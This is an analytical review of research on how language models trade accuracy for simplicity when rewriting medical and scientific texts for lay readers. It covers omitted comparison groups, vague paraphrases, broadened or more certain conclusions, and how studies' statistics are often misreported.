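Both models were less accurate at the lowest grades, which supports the claim of a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy within a model. The sample is small, though, and GPT-4 barely declined on one of the three sets (from 4.50 at grade 11 to 4.40 at grade 2). The task in that set was to write a sentence that follows from a line in a patient's record, so the model could leave things out. With training, Llama 3 was also about as accurate at grade 5 as GPT-4 was at grade 11.

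The researchers' examples show the kinds of errors that occur at the lowest reading levels. The trained model turned "increasing chest pain episodes" into "he gets hurt in his chest a lot", which suggests an injury. At grade 2, it described an X-ray of the spine that involves injecting dye as "A special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside." Tran and colleagues praise this sentence for avoiding jargon, but it would describe an MRI scan equally well and gives the patient no warning of the injection.

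In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Mustakova and Sorokin found that accuracy dropped suddenly rather than gradually as the text got simpler. They trained an 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT model to rewrite short Russian passages for foreign learners at three levels: B1 (intermediate), A2 (elementary) and A1 (beginner). Half of the test passages came from a popular science publication. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics rated 60 rewrites from 1 to 5 on whether they kept the important content, changed facts or added anything unsupported.

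| Level | Words per sentence | Rating, educational texts | Rating, science texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 17.8 | n/a | n/a |
| B1 | 9.4 | 4.87 | 4.93 |
| A2 | 6.0 | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| A1 | 3.5 | 3.53 | 3.53 |

Cutting the average sentence from almost 18 words to six barely reduced accuracy, but cutting it to three and a half lowered the score by more than a point. In one example, the B1 and A2 versions keep the source's figure of 500 photographs that researchers took, while the A1 version has "many photos". In another, a remark about the high price of urban land becomes "The city is expensive."

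The training may explain part of the drop. Mustakova and Sorokin selected the model's training examples by an automatic difficulty score and did not score whether the meaning was preserved, so nothing discouraged the model from dropping content to reach A1. Fluency also fell sharply at that level, to between 3.1 and 3.3. This model failed at A1, but the result does not show that every model must.

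*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026) also suggests that simpler text can be less accurate, but it is weaker evidence. Its pipeline prompted GPT-4o repeatedly until the summaries were readable enough, and the more readable summaries did not always preserve the original meaning. Both readability and preservation of meaning were scored automatically.

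In all such experiments, the reading level a model reaches matters more than the level in the prompt. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a scoping review, reports that GPT-4 reached a fifth-grade target in only two of seven attempts and a sixth-grade target in eight of 12. If a model writes at its usual level despite the instruction, its accuracy will stay the same.

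### Newer models and questions from patients

The models that did worst in these comparisons were small or old. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that stronger models lose much less accuracy. The study tested four models in December 2025 and January 2026 on 400 questions about eye conditions, collected from YouTube comments. Each model answered every question once with no instruction about readability and three times with instructions to match the question's reading level. One of these three prompts stated the level, which a separate program had calculated. Another gave the model the readability formula and asked it to calculate the level. The third asked it to infer the level from the question's wording. The table gives the share of accurate answers.

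| Model | No instruction | Level stated | Formula given | Level inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 100% | 99.75% | 99.5% | 99.75% |
| Gemini 3 | 98.75% | 98.25% | 98.5% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 95.75% | 97% | 97.25% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 90% | 85.5% | 83.75% | 86.25% |

None of the changes for the three large models was statistically significant. The small open model, GPT-OSS-20b, lost 6.25 points when given the formula, the only significant drop within any model. That prompt also made the model do arithmetic before answering, so simpler wording may not have been the cause.

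The column for the stated level is the most informative because GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 matched the question's level closely when it was stated (kappas of 0.90 and 0.94). When GPT 5.2 had to apply the formula itself, it hardly matched the level (kappa of 0.13), so its 99.5% score there is weak evidence about whether simpler text is less accurate.

These results don't transfer directly to simplification. The models were answering questions rather than rewriting a source, so they could choose what to mention. Only 160 of the 400 questions were at the basic level, so the target text was often moderately or very difficult. Language models rated the accuracy of the other models' answers, and their ratings agreed well with an ophthalmologist's on a sample of 640 answers (a kappa of 0.79). They compared each answer with an ophthalmologist's reference answer, and an answer could leave out details and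 still count as accurate. Completeness was rated separately on a three-point scale, and the scores for GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 both fell from 2.91 with no instruction to 2.80 with a stated level.

Doctors found a similar pattern in explanations of childhood illnesses. In *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication*, Amin, Skaggs and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT explain 200 conditions and symptoms. For each one, they selected a text at each of four reading levels, which they calculated from the texts ChatGPT actually produced. Three professors then corrected errors and added missing information. They left 93.5% of the texts for grades 5 to 6 unchanged, compared with 95.0% of those for grades 11 to 12. The study doesn't name the version of ChatGPT.

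Almost no accuracy was lost, but the easiest texts had a median of 97 words and the hardest 357. A model that explains asthma from scratch in 97 words can stick to facts that are easy to state, while a model that simplifies a trial report has to work with what the report contains. The professors seem to have accepted that a short text for young readers would cover less, since the few texts they edited at the lowest level gained a median of only six words.

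In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, a panel of experts rated leaflets that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot wrote about uncommon retinal conditions. Asking the models for a seventh-grade reading level did not significantly change accuracy or completeness. The panel most often criticized the seventh-grade leaflets for leaving out the need for long-term monitoring.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

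Simplifying a text does not always make it less accurate, at least if simplicity is measured by Flesch-Kincaid grade. Splitting the invented sentence about the diabetes drug into three made the text longer but kept every qualifier, and it lowered the grade almost as much as cutting the sentence to "The drug reduces pain".

In a separate part of the 2024 PLABA task, where systems replaced or explained single terms, greater accuracy and simplicity also seem to have come with greater length. The system with the best scores for accuracy (95.57) and simplicity (98.54) scored only 58.98 for brevity, while the briefest system scored 87.43 for brevity and 80.56 for accuracy. Ondov and colleagues found that complete replacements tended to be less brief. The human experts in the comparison of Mistral and Qwen also made their texts 9% longer than the originals, while both models made theirs about 16%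 shorter.

Simplicity and accuracy do conflict when the writer has no room to expand. Any writer who must summarize a 344-token abstract in 116 tokens has to leave out some of the trial. A strict vocabulary limit has a similar effect, because a beginner's word list may have no word for "placebo", and defining it using only that list could take several sentences. How much accuracy a simplification must lose therefore depends on its length limit and its reader's vocabulary.

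## Information that goes missing

An omission can mislead readers even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose a trial finds that pain fell by 30% in people who took a drug and by 28% in people who took a placebo. The sentence "Pain fell by 30% in people who took the drug" is accurate, but readers who don't know about the placebo group will probably credit the drug with the whole improvement. Readers tend to assume that nothing would have changed without the drug if the text omits the comparison group, and that the finding applies to them if it omits the population studied.

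A check for unsupported claims can't detect omissions, because the source entails every sentence that is left. To find them, a checker has to test whether the simplified text entails each fact in the source. Nearly every simplification leaves out some facts, so someone must also decide which of them matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) argue that omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations for this reason. They cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. Those summaries were for clinicians, so the proportions may differ in texts for patients.

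### The folate trial

Leaving out a single group can matter a lot, as in the GPT-4 summary in FactPICO that omitted the general advice on healthy eating. GPT-4 was summarizing the abstract of *The impact of MTHFR 677C → T risk knowledge* (O’Donovan, Walsh and colleagues, 2016), a diet trial that tested whether people eat more folate, a B vitamin, after learning that they carry a gene variant that may increase their need for it. The trial randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received general advice on healthy eating, and the other three received increasingly personalized advice. Only the most personalized advice took genes into account, and only the group that received it learned whether they carried the variant.

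The main analysis compared carriers and non-carriers from that group with the people who got general advice. Folate intake is in micrograms per 10 megajoules of food energy.

| | Learned their gene status | Intake at the start | Intake after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | Yes | 412 | 427 |
| Non-carriers | Yes | 391 | 410 |
| General advice | No | 410 | 410 |

The changes did not differ significantly between the three groups.

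GPT-4's summary describes the participants as people who learned their gene status, but only one of the four groups did. It reports no difference in folate intake between people with and without the risk gene and concludes that "knowing if they have the risk gene didn't make people eat healthier".

That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison in the summary. Carriers and non-carriers had both learned their gene status, so comparing them can't show whether learning it changes what people eat. If the news had made everyone eat far more folate, the two groups would still have come out equal. Testing for an effect requires comparing them with the general-advice group, which wasn't told its gene status. The averages lean slightly toward an effect, since intake rose by similar amounts in both informed groups and stayed flat in the general-advice group, although chance could easily explain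 the difference (p = 0.131). GPT-4's conclusion happens to agree with the trial's main result, but a reader can't tell that from the summary.

The abstract may have contributed to the error. It mentions the control group in its methods and results, but its conclusion compares only carriers with non-carriers, and GPT-4 made the same comparison. The full paper also reports that, among participants whose advice included a folate goal, the change in intake differed significantly between non-carriers and the general-advice group. The abstract omits this result, so a model working only from the abstract could not have included it.

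### Which parts of a trial survive

For all three models in FactPICO, raters scored the summaries higher on interventions and outcomes than on populations and comparators. The rating rules may explain part of the gap. Under Joseph and colleagues' guidelines, the critical details of a population include both its demographics and its medical condition, and a comparator has to be recognizable as what the treatment was compared with. A summary could leave out minor outcome measures without losing points.

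Models also seem to give comparisons a low priority. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by having 13 models, up to GPT-4o, summarize 200 trial abstracts at five lengths from 10 to 200 words. The researchers measured how fully the summaries answered 21 questions about a trial, and asked the models and three physicians to rate each question's importance. The table shows five of the questions, with all scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

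| Question | How fully summaries answered it | Models' rating | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| What was the main intervention? | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| How did the intervention and control groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| What were the significant statistical results? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| What did the study recommend? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

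The summaries covered the study's recommendations better than its comparison with the control group, though the physicians considered the comparison more important. The models gave the same ranking as the physicians when asked, so a model's stated priorities are a poor predictor of what its summaries will include.

The low score for comparisons may be partly an artefact of the scoring method. The researchers scored each summary by the share of a full answer's facts that it supported, so a summary could lose points for leaving out a comparison's numbers even if it made clear which group did better. Patients might also care more about recommendations than physicians do.

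### Questions that expose what is missing

Readers can't ask about a fact they don't know exists, so Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *InfoLossQA*, tried attaching questions and answers about lost information to a simplified text. They had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rewrite 104 trial abstracts for an average adult. Three linguistics students then compared the rewrites with the originals, with two students working separately on each abstract. The students imagined a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial, and wrote a question and answer for each loss that might matter to that patient.

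This produced 1,000 pairs, almost ten per abstract. The simplified texts were on average only 13% shorter than the originals, so lack of space can't explain most of the losses.

One abstract reported that arm-cranking exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm more when combined with electrical stimulation of the lower limbs, in both single and repeated sessions. GPT-4 wrote that the combination could improve "arm function" and dropped the detail about sessions. The missing detail is a deletion, and "arm function" is what Trienes and colleagues call an oversimplification, a replacement so vague that the original meaning is lost. A question about the deletion can be about the timeframes over which the stimulation helps, but it can't mention "acute and chronic applications", because someone who read only the simplified text would not know that the study looked at both.

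Vague replacements accounted for 74.1% of the losses and deletions for 25.9%. A vague replacement can be harder to notice than a deletion. For example, "improves arm function" looks complete and suggests a stronger arm. The percentages cover only the losses the students recorded and don't measure how much of each abstract was lost. They also varied by student, with one classing 90.1% of losses as vague replacements and another 68.7%. Pairs of students agreed only moderately on which source sentences had lost information (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50).

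The methods sections of the abstracts accounted for 41.7% of the losses and the conclusions for only 3.5%. This may be another reason populations and comparators are often lost, since researchers usually describe them in the methods, while the treatment and main outcome tend to come up again in the conclusion. About a third of the questions were about how the researchers had done something, and a quarter were about what a vague term referred to, such as which kind of hip surgery patients had. Trienes and colleagues rarely found that a basic topic, such as the new treatment, was missing altogether.

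The researchers also tested whether models could find the missing information. Three models were given the original and simplified texts and asked to write questions and answers about it. A fourth method used GPT-4 to split the original into small facts and a separate program to check whether the simplified text entailed each one. GPT-4 then wrote questions about the facts that were not entailed. The table shows how many of the students' questions each method recovered, and how many of its own questions the simplified text already answered.

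| Method | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Missed | Pointless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.1% | 3.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Fact-by-fact check | 22.9% | 20.0% | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 16.2% | 4.4% | 79.3% | 46.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 14.2% | 4.1% | 81.8% | 37.3% |

The fact-by-fact check recovered the most losses at least partly, but it produced an average of 16.5 questions per text. GPT-4's answers were fully correct 94% of the time, so its main difficulty was choosing the same losses as the students. Some misses are differences of opinion, since the students often disagreed with each other too.

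Later models also had trouble with a much simpler version of the task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. But when the researchers inserted stray lines into poems, the three models they tested found almost all of them. The researchers suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which relates parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is absent. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores considerably. These models are no longer current, but omissions are also harder to find in a simplified text, because the surrounding words change too.

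To judge which omissions matter, Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record doctors would cover in their own summaries. A language model then checked whether an AI-written summary covered the 100 highest-ranked sentences. The researchers tested this on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance. A similar tool for lay texts would have to learn what patients need, which may differ from what doctors write for each other.

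### Exact terms and vague paraphrases

Readers may prefer a simplified text without noticing what it has lost. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, scientists and engineers from other fields compared expert summaries of language technology papers with GPT-4o-mini's simplified versions. In 70 of 92 judgements, they chose the model's version as the one that made the paper's main objective easier to understand, but nobody tested whether they had understood it correctly.

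One paper described a sentence-analysis method that relied on approximations because the exact calculation was "NP-hard". The model wrote that an exact solution was "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)". Without the term in brackets, readers might assume a faster computer would solve the problem, but NP-hard means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The same rewrite turned an F1 score of 86.6% into "an accuracy of 86.6%". Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while F1 combines precision and recall, and the two can differ widely.

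Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries. In one, they changed the model's "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". The edited summaries had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.0, compared with 12.1 for the model's versions. The researchers did not ask the original readers to judge the edited summaries.

People also choose vague replacements. In *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification*, Hayakawa, Bott and Saggion (2025) cite a word-replacement test that includes a sentence about two zoom lenses set to the same focal length. People most often suggested "main" and "central" to replace "focal", so a system gets full marks for writing "main length", which means nothing, while a reader could at least look up "focal length". Hayakawa and colleagues argue that leaving a hard word alone can be better than replacing it badly.

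### When an omission is harmful

A lay text has to leave things out. Trienes and colleagues chose not to list every piece of lost information, partly because the list would probably overwhelm readers. The 2026 SimpleText task requires systems to remove unnecessary statistical detail, according to *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*. For *ReLay*, medical annotators chose comprehension questions about a study's motivation and results, and excluded methodological details as less critical for lay readers.

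It is reasonable to exclude many details of a study's methods, but not all of them. The control group in the folate trial is part of the methods, and the result makes no sense without it. A more useful test is whether restoring the missing fact would change what the reader concludes or does.

| Missing or blurred fact | Would it make a difference? |
|---|---|
| The general-advice group in the folate trial | Yes. Someone thinking of paying for gene-based diet advice needs to know whether it worked better than ordinary advice. |
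| "Arm function" instead of artery function | Yes. Someone with a weak arm might take up the exercise for the wrong reason. |
| The number of research centres in the folate trial | No, for nearly all readers. |
| An anaesthetic given with both drugs in a comparison of morphine and a steroid | Usually not, because both groups received it. It would matter to someone who is allergic to it. |

The last example comes from FactPICO, where a medical student rated the description of the treatments as accurate because the missing anaesthetic didn't seem very important. The exception for allergies shows that anyone applying the test needs to have a particular reader in mind and, ideally, a particular decision.

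Some automated checks use a similar idea. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier system, MED-OMIT, that weights each missing fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) prompts a model to look for omissions that could harm a patient and to grade the harm from "none" to "high". But harm alone is too narrow a standard for simplification. Leaving out the control group in the folate trial would probably harm nobody, but it would keep readers from understanding what the trial found.

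Researchers can also ask readers questions that matter to a decision and see which ones they can't answer from the simplified text. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2024) used reading-comprehension questions this way. Readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable, even with the best of the trained systems. How serious that is depends on whether readers need to know the answers.

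## Conclusions made broader or more certain

A model can make a claim broader or more certain by dropping a qualifier, but it can also do so without omitting anything, for instance by changing the tense of a verb.

### Six changes in wording

Most of the examples below come from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared thousands of model-written summaries with their sources. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the radiology example, and *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj and colleagues) is the source of the surgical one.

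| Change | Source | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Limited claim to generic | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| Past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats |
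| Finding to recommendation | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |
| "May" to "does" | A lung disease is one possible reason for extra space behind the breastbone (paraphrased) | The lung disease is the reason (paraphrased) |
| Association to cause | Each extra healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes | Each extra healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" of diabetes |
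| "No difference" to "not enough evidence" | "There was no difference in operating time or perioperative complication rates." | "there was not enough evidence to determine if there was an important difference" |

In the first example, the source refers to the people in an experiment, while "individuals" could mean anyone. A generic statement can also remove several limits at once. One abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. This description omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it calls the drug safe, though the abstract's conclusion did not mention safety.

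Changing a finding from the past tense to the present implies that what happened in the study happens in general. The difference is slight in the coffee and heartbeat example, but it would matter more if the participants had been unusual. Turning a finding into a recommendation goes further, because a recommendation also depends on side effects, costs and alternatives that the study may not have examined. The researchers in the diet example did support using the Mediterranean diet, so the model's main addition was the word "preferred", which ranks it above other diets.

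Cochrane's medical reviewers generally use "may" for low-certainty evidence, "probably" for moderate certainty and a plain verb for high certainty. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" therefore raises the stated certainty by two levels.

In the diabetes example, the women with more healthy factors may also have been richer or healthier to begin with, so their lower risk does not prove that the factors caused it. The word "lowers" means that they did. Peters and Chin-Yee list this pair as a change of tense because their scheme has no category for causation.

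In the surgical example, the model instead made a finding less certain. Suppose that 10% of patients have complications after either of two operations. In a large study, the confidence interval for the difference might extend one percentage point in either direction, which is good evidence that the operations are about equally safe. In a small study, it might extend eight points in either direction, which leaves open a large difference. The large study's result can be summarised as "no difference" and the small study's as "not enough evidence". Researchers often write "no difference" when they only mean that a difference was not statistically significant, so an abstract doesn't always give a model enough information to distinguish the two findings.

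In another example from Devaraj and colleagues, the source described studies as having "methodological limitations", which the model changed to the harsher "of poor quality".

### How often models broadened conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarize abstracts from leading journals, 100 of them medical and 100 from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. In total, the models produced 4,900 summaries. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025. None of the ten is current.

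Two researchers coded each text as "generalized" if at least one of its conclusions was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries, and Peters and Chin-Yee report high agreement (kappas of 0.79 to 0.95).

The abstracts were summarized using three prompts. The simple prompt asked for a summary, the systematic prompt told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries of medical abstracts had generalized conclusions, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves.

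| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | n/a | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | n/a | n/a |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | n/a | n/a |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |

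Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, without having tested it, that training on human ratings may be responsible, since raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable.

None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude did not tend to overgeneralize. That is a fair conclusion for Claude 2, which produced 19 generalized summaries, compared with 20 generalized abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no difference. Its rate was twice that of the abstracts and only one point below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers count as significantly different. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets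 the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set for this analysis.

The raw counts also suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened conclusions. It turned 22 restricted abstracts into generalized summaries and did the reverse twice. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than competitors from the same period and was the only model that produced fewer generalized summaries with the accuracy prompt than with the simple one.

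### What "39 times" and "73%" mean

Peters and Chin-Yee report many of their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it doesn't:

odds = share / (1 − share)

With the simple prompt, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's 100 summaries were generalized, compared with 20 of the 100 abstracts.

| | Abstracts | Summaries | Ratio |
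|---|---|---|---|
| Share generalized | 20% | 89% | 4.45 |
| Odds | 20 / 80 = 0.25 | 89 / 11 = 8.09 | about 32 |

Both ratios describe the same data. The odds ratio is much larger because it divides by the number of summaries that were not generalized, which was only 11. The study's own odds ratio for LLaMA 3.3 is 39, from a regression that also accounts for the prompt and other settings. The researchers describe it as making generalized conclusions 39 times more likely, which cannot be true of the probability, because 39 times 20% is 780%.

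For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarizes research for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion compared with the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little more than twice the experts' rate.

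The figure of 4.85 also averages models with very different results. Compared with the experts, GPT-4 Turbo had an odds ratio between 2.1 and 6.5 in four rounds of testing, ChatGPT-4o had 17 and DeepSeek had 29. The comparison included no Claude models. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles.

The study's other headline figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Each percentage comes from subtracting the total of generalized abstracts from the total of generalized summaries. With the accuracy prompt, 93 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries and 20 of the abstracts were generalized, which gives 73. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 abstracts and narrowed two, which gives 69.

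The difference also understates how readily the model broadened conclusions. Since 20 abstracts were already generalized, only 80 could be broadened, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of them (91%) with the accuracy prompt. But Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* overstates the result when it reports "inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases", because the researchers did not check whether the broader conclusions were inaccurate.

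### Whether the broader claims were errors

*AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post by Grawitch about the study, mainly objects that the coding can't separate exaggeration from reasonable generalization. A finding from one trial may be so well established that stating it as a general truth is reasonable. Grawitch also objects to using abstracts as the standard, because they are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Researchers routinely generalize further in the discussion section than most of the summaries did, and people who read a summary expect some interpretation. The expert summaries are a narrow standard too, because they are written for clinicians.

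Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated much of this. They accept that some generalizations are justified and that generics can make science easier to follow. But a user who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to extend the findings, and the original researchers may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked evidence for it. They also agree that Journal Watch does not represent all human writers, since press officers, for example, have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

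This is a good defence of faithfulness as a standard, but it doesn't show that the coding identifies the changes that matter. In practice, it seems to measure tense. The researchers break down the older models' results by type of change for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of abstracts that became generalized equals the number that moved from past to present tense. The definitions make this likely, because generics are always in the present tense and recommendations nearly always are.

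Some of the changes counted as overgeneralizations are tiny. One abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers than no surgery among adults with obesity. DeepSeek kept the population and the comparison but changed "was associated" to "is associated". Added recommendations, which could do more harm, were rare. The older models added them to between 1 and 10 of the 200 abstracts, and with the simple and systematic prompts they removed recommendations more often than they added them.

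The style of the journals also affects the results. Medical journals tend to report findings in the past tense, and only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. When the four older models summarized the multidisciplinary abstracts with the simple prompt, between 83 and 91 of the summaries were generalized, which is little net change. Nearly all of the increase came from medicine. The study's results probably partly reflect models' tendency to write in much the same style whatever the source.

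The rates may not carry over to simplification either, because the prompts asked for summaries and did not mention lay readers. A plain-language rewrite of an abstract might use the present tense more often, but it could also keep more detail if it didn't have to be short.

### Certainty in newer models

A claim can become broader without becoming more certain. Many of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralized still had a hedge such as "suggests" or "may". Belem and colleagues measured certainty directly, using newer models and tasks that included simplification.

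In one study, five models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or in the style of *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

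In a test with 129 annotators, agreement on this judgement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). The model judge matched the annotators' average opinion better than a typical annotator did (a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34). The rates are best read as estimates of how an average reader would see the change.

When models simplified radiology sentences for patients, they changed the certainty in 12.5% to 26.8% of cases. Four of the five models did so less often than when they paraphrased the same sentences without simplifying them. Writing for a lay reader therefore doesn't seem to be what distorts certainty. Models changed certainty much more often when writing in news style, in 44% to 75% of sentences. Human journalists reporting the same findings changed it in 23.9% of cases, though they may have had more context.

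Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on two of the tasks.

| Model | News style: more certain | News style: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All three models increased the certainty of radiology findings more often than they reduced it. But when writing in news style, GPT-5.4 weakened about twice as many claims as it strengthened. Inflated certainty is therefore common but not universal in newer models, and a model's results on one task do not reliably predict its results on another.

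The models strengthened hedged claims most often. Four of the five original models strengthened 50% to 75% of the scientific findings that expressed the least certainty. Some of this is unavoidable, since a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. But the models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain findings, which had just as little room to become more certain.

Repeated rewriting made the problem worse for medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This could matter when someone simplifies a text that a model has already summarized.

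The researchers also had the models rework 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what Peters and Chin-Yee did. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They have not yet checked these judgements of longer texts against human judgements.

Grawitch tested two newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Peters and Chin-Yee's article, using the three prompts from that study. The models did not reliably produce the generalizations. This smaller test used one article and two models, so it shows only that the older rates may be out of date.

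### Certainty in summaries of Cochrane reviews

Cochrane reviews are a demanding test because many of their conclusions are uncertain. Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025), in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, had ChatGPT-4 rewrite 275 abstracts of Cochrane reviews on cancer treatments. It wrote three versions of each, one aimed at a sixth-grade reading level, one more emotional and one easier to read. Two assessors then classified each conclusion as positive, negative or equal if the evidence was conclusive, and as inconclusive or unclear if it was not.

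Each review stayed in the same category in every version, even when ChatGPT-4 was asked for more emotion. The scheme separates "equal" from "inconclusive", so ChatGPT-4 apparently avoided confusing "no difference" with "not enough evidence", an error Devaraj and colleagues found in an older model.

However, the categories are too coarse to detect smaller changes. For example, "the drug probably reduces pain slightly" could become "the drug reduces pain" and still count as a positive conclusion. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT-4 kept the overall conclusion but weak evidence that it kept the degree of certainty.

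*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial with 453 readers. Readers understood ChatGPT-assisted summaries as well as those by human writers. The trial doesn't settle whether language models make conclusions broader or more certain, because people had checked the ChatGPT-assisted summaries and corrected numerical errors before it began, and certainty wording was not one of the outcomes.

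### Prompts and temperature

Contrary to its purpose, the accuracy prompt in Peters and Chin-Yee's study raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26) compared with the simple prompt. DeepSeek changed the most, from 46 generalized summaries to 87. The researchers speculate that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

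The accuracy prompt may have increased the number of summaries counted as generalized by making them longer. A text counted as generalized if it contained even one general conclusion, so a longer summary had more chances to qualify, even if its individual sentences were no less faithful. The analysis did not adjust for length, and the study tested only one wording of the prompt.

Belem and colleagues reduced changes in certainty by adding three instructions to the original prompts for scientific findings, first to keep the meaning, then to avoid adding unsupported content, and finally to leave the certainty unchanged. With all three, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style. Only the instruction about certainty removed the bias toward stronger claims, after which increases and decreases in certainty were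 roughly balanced.

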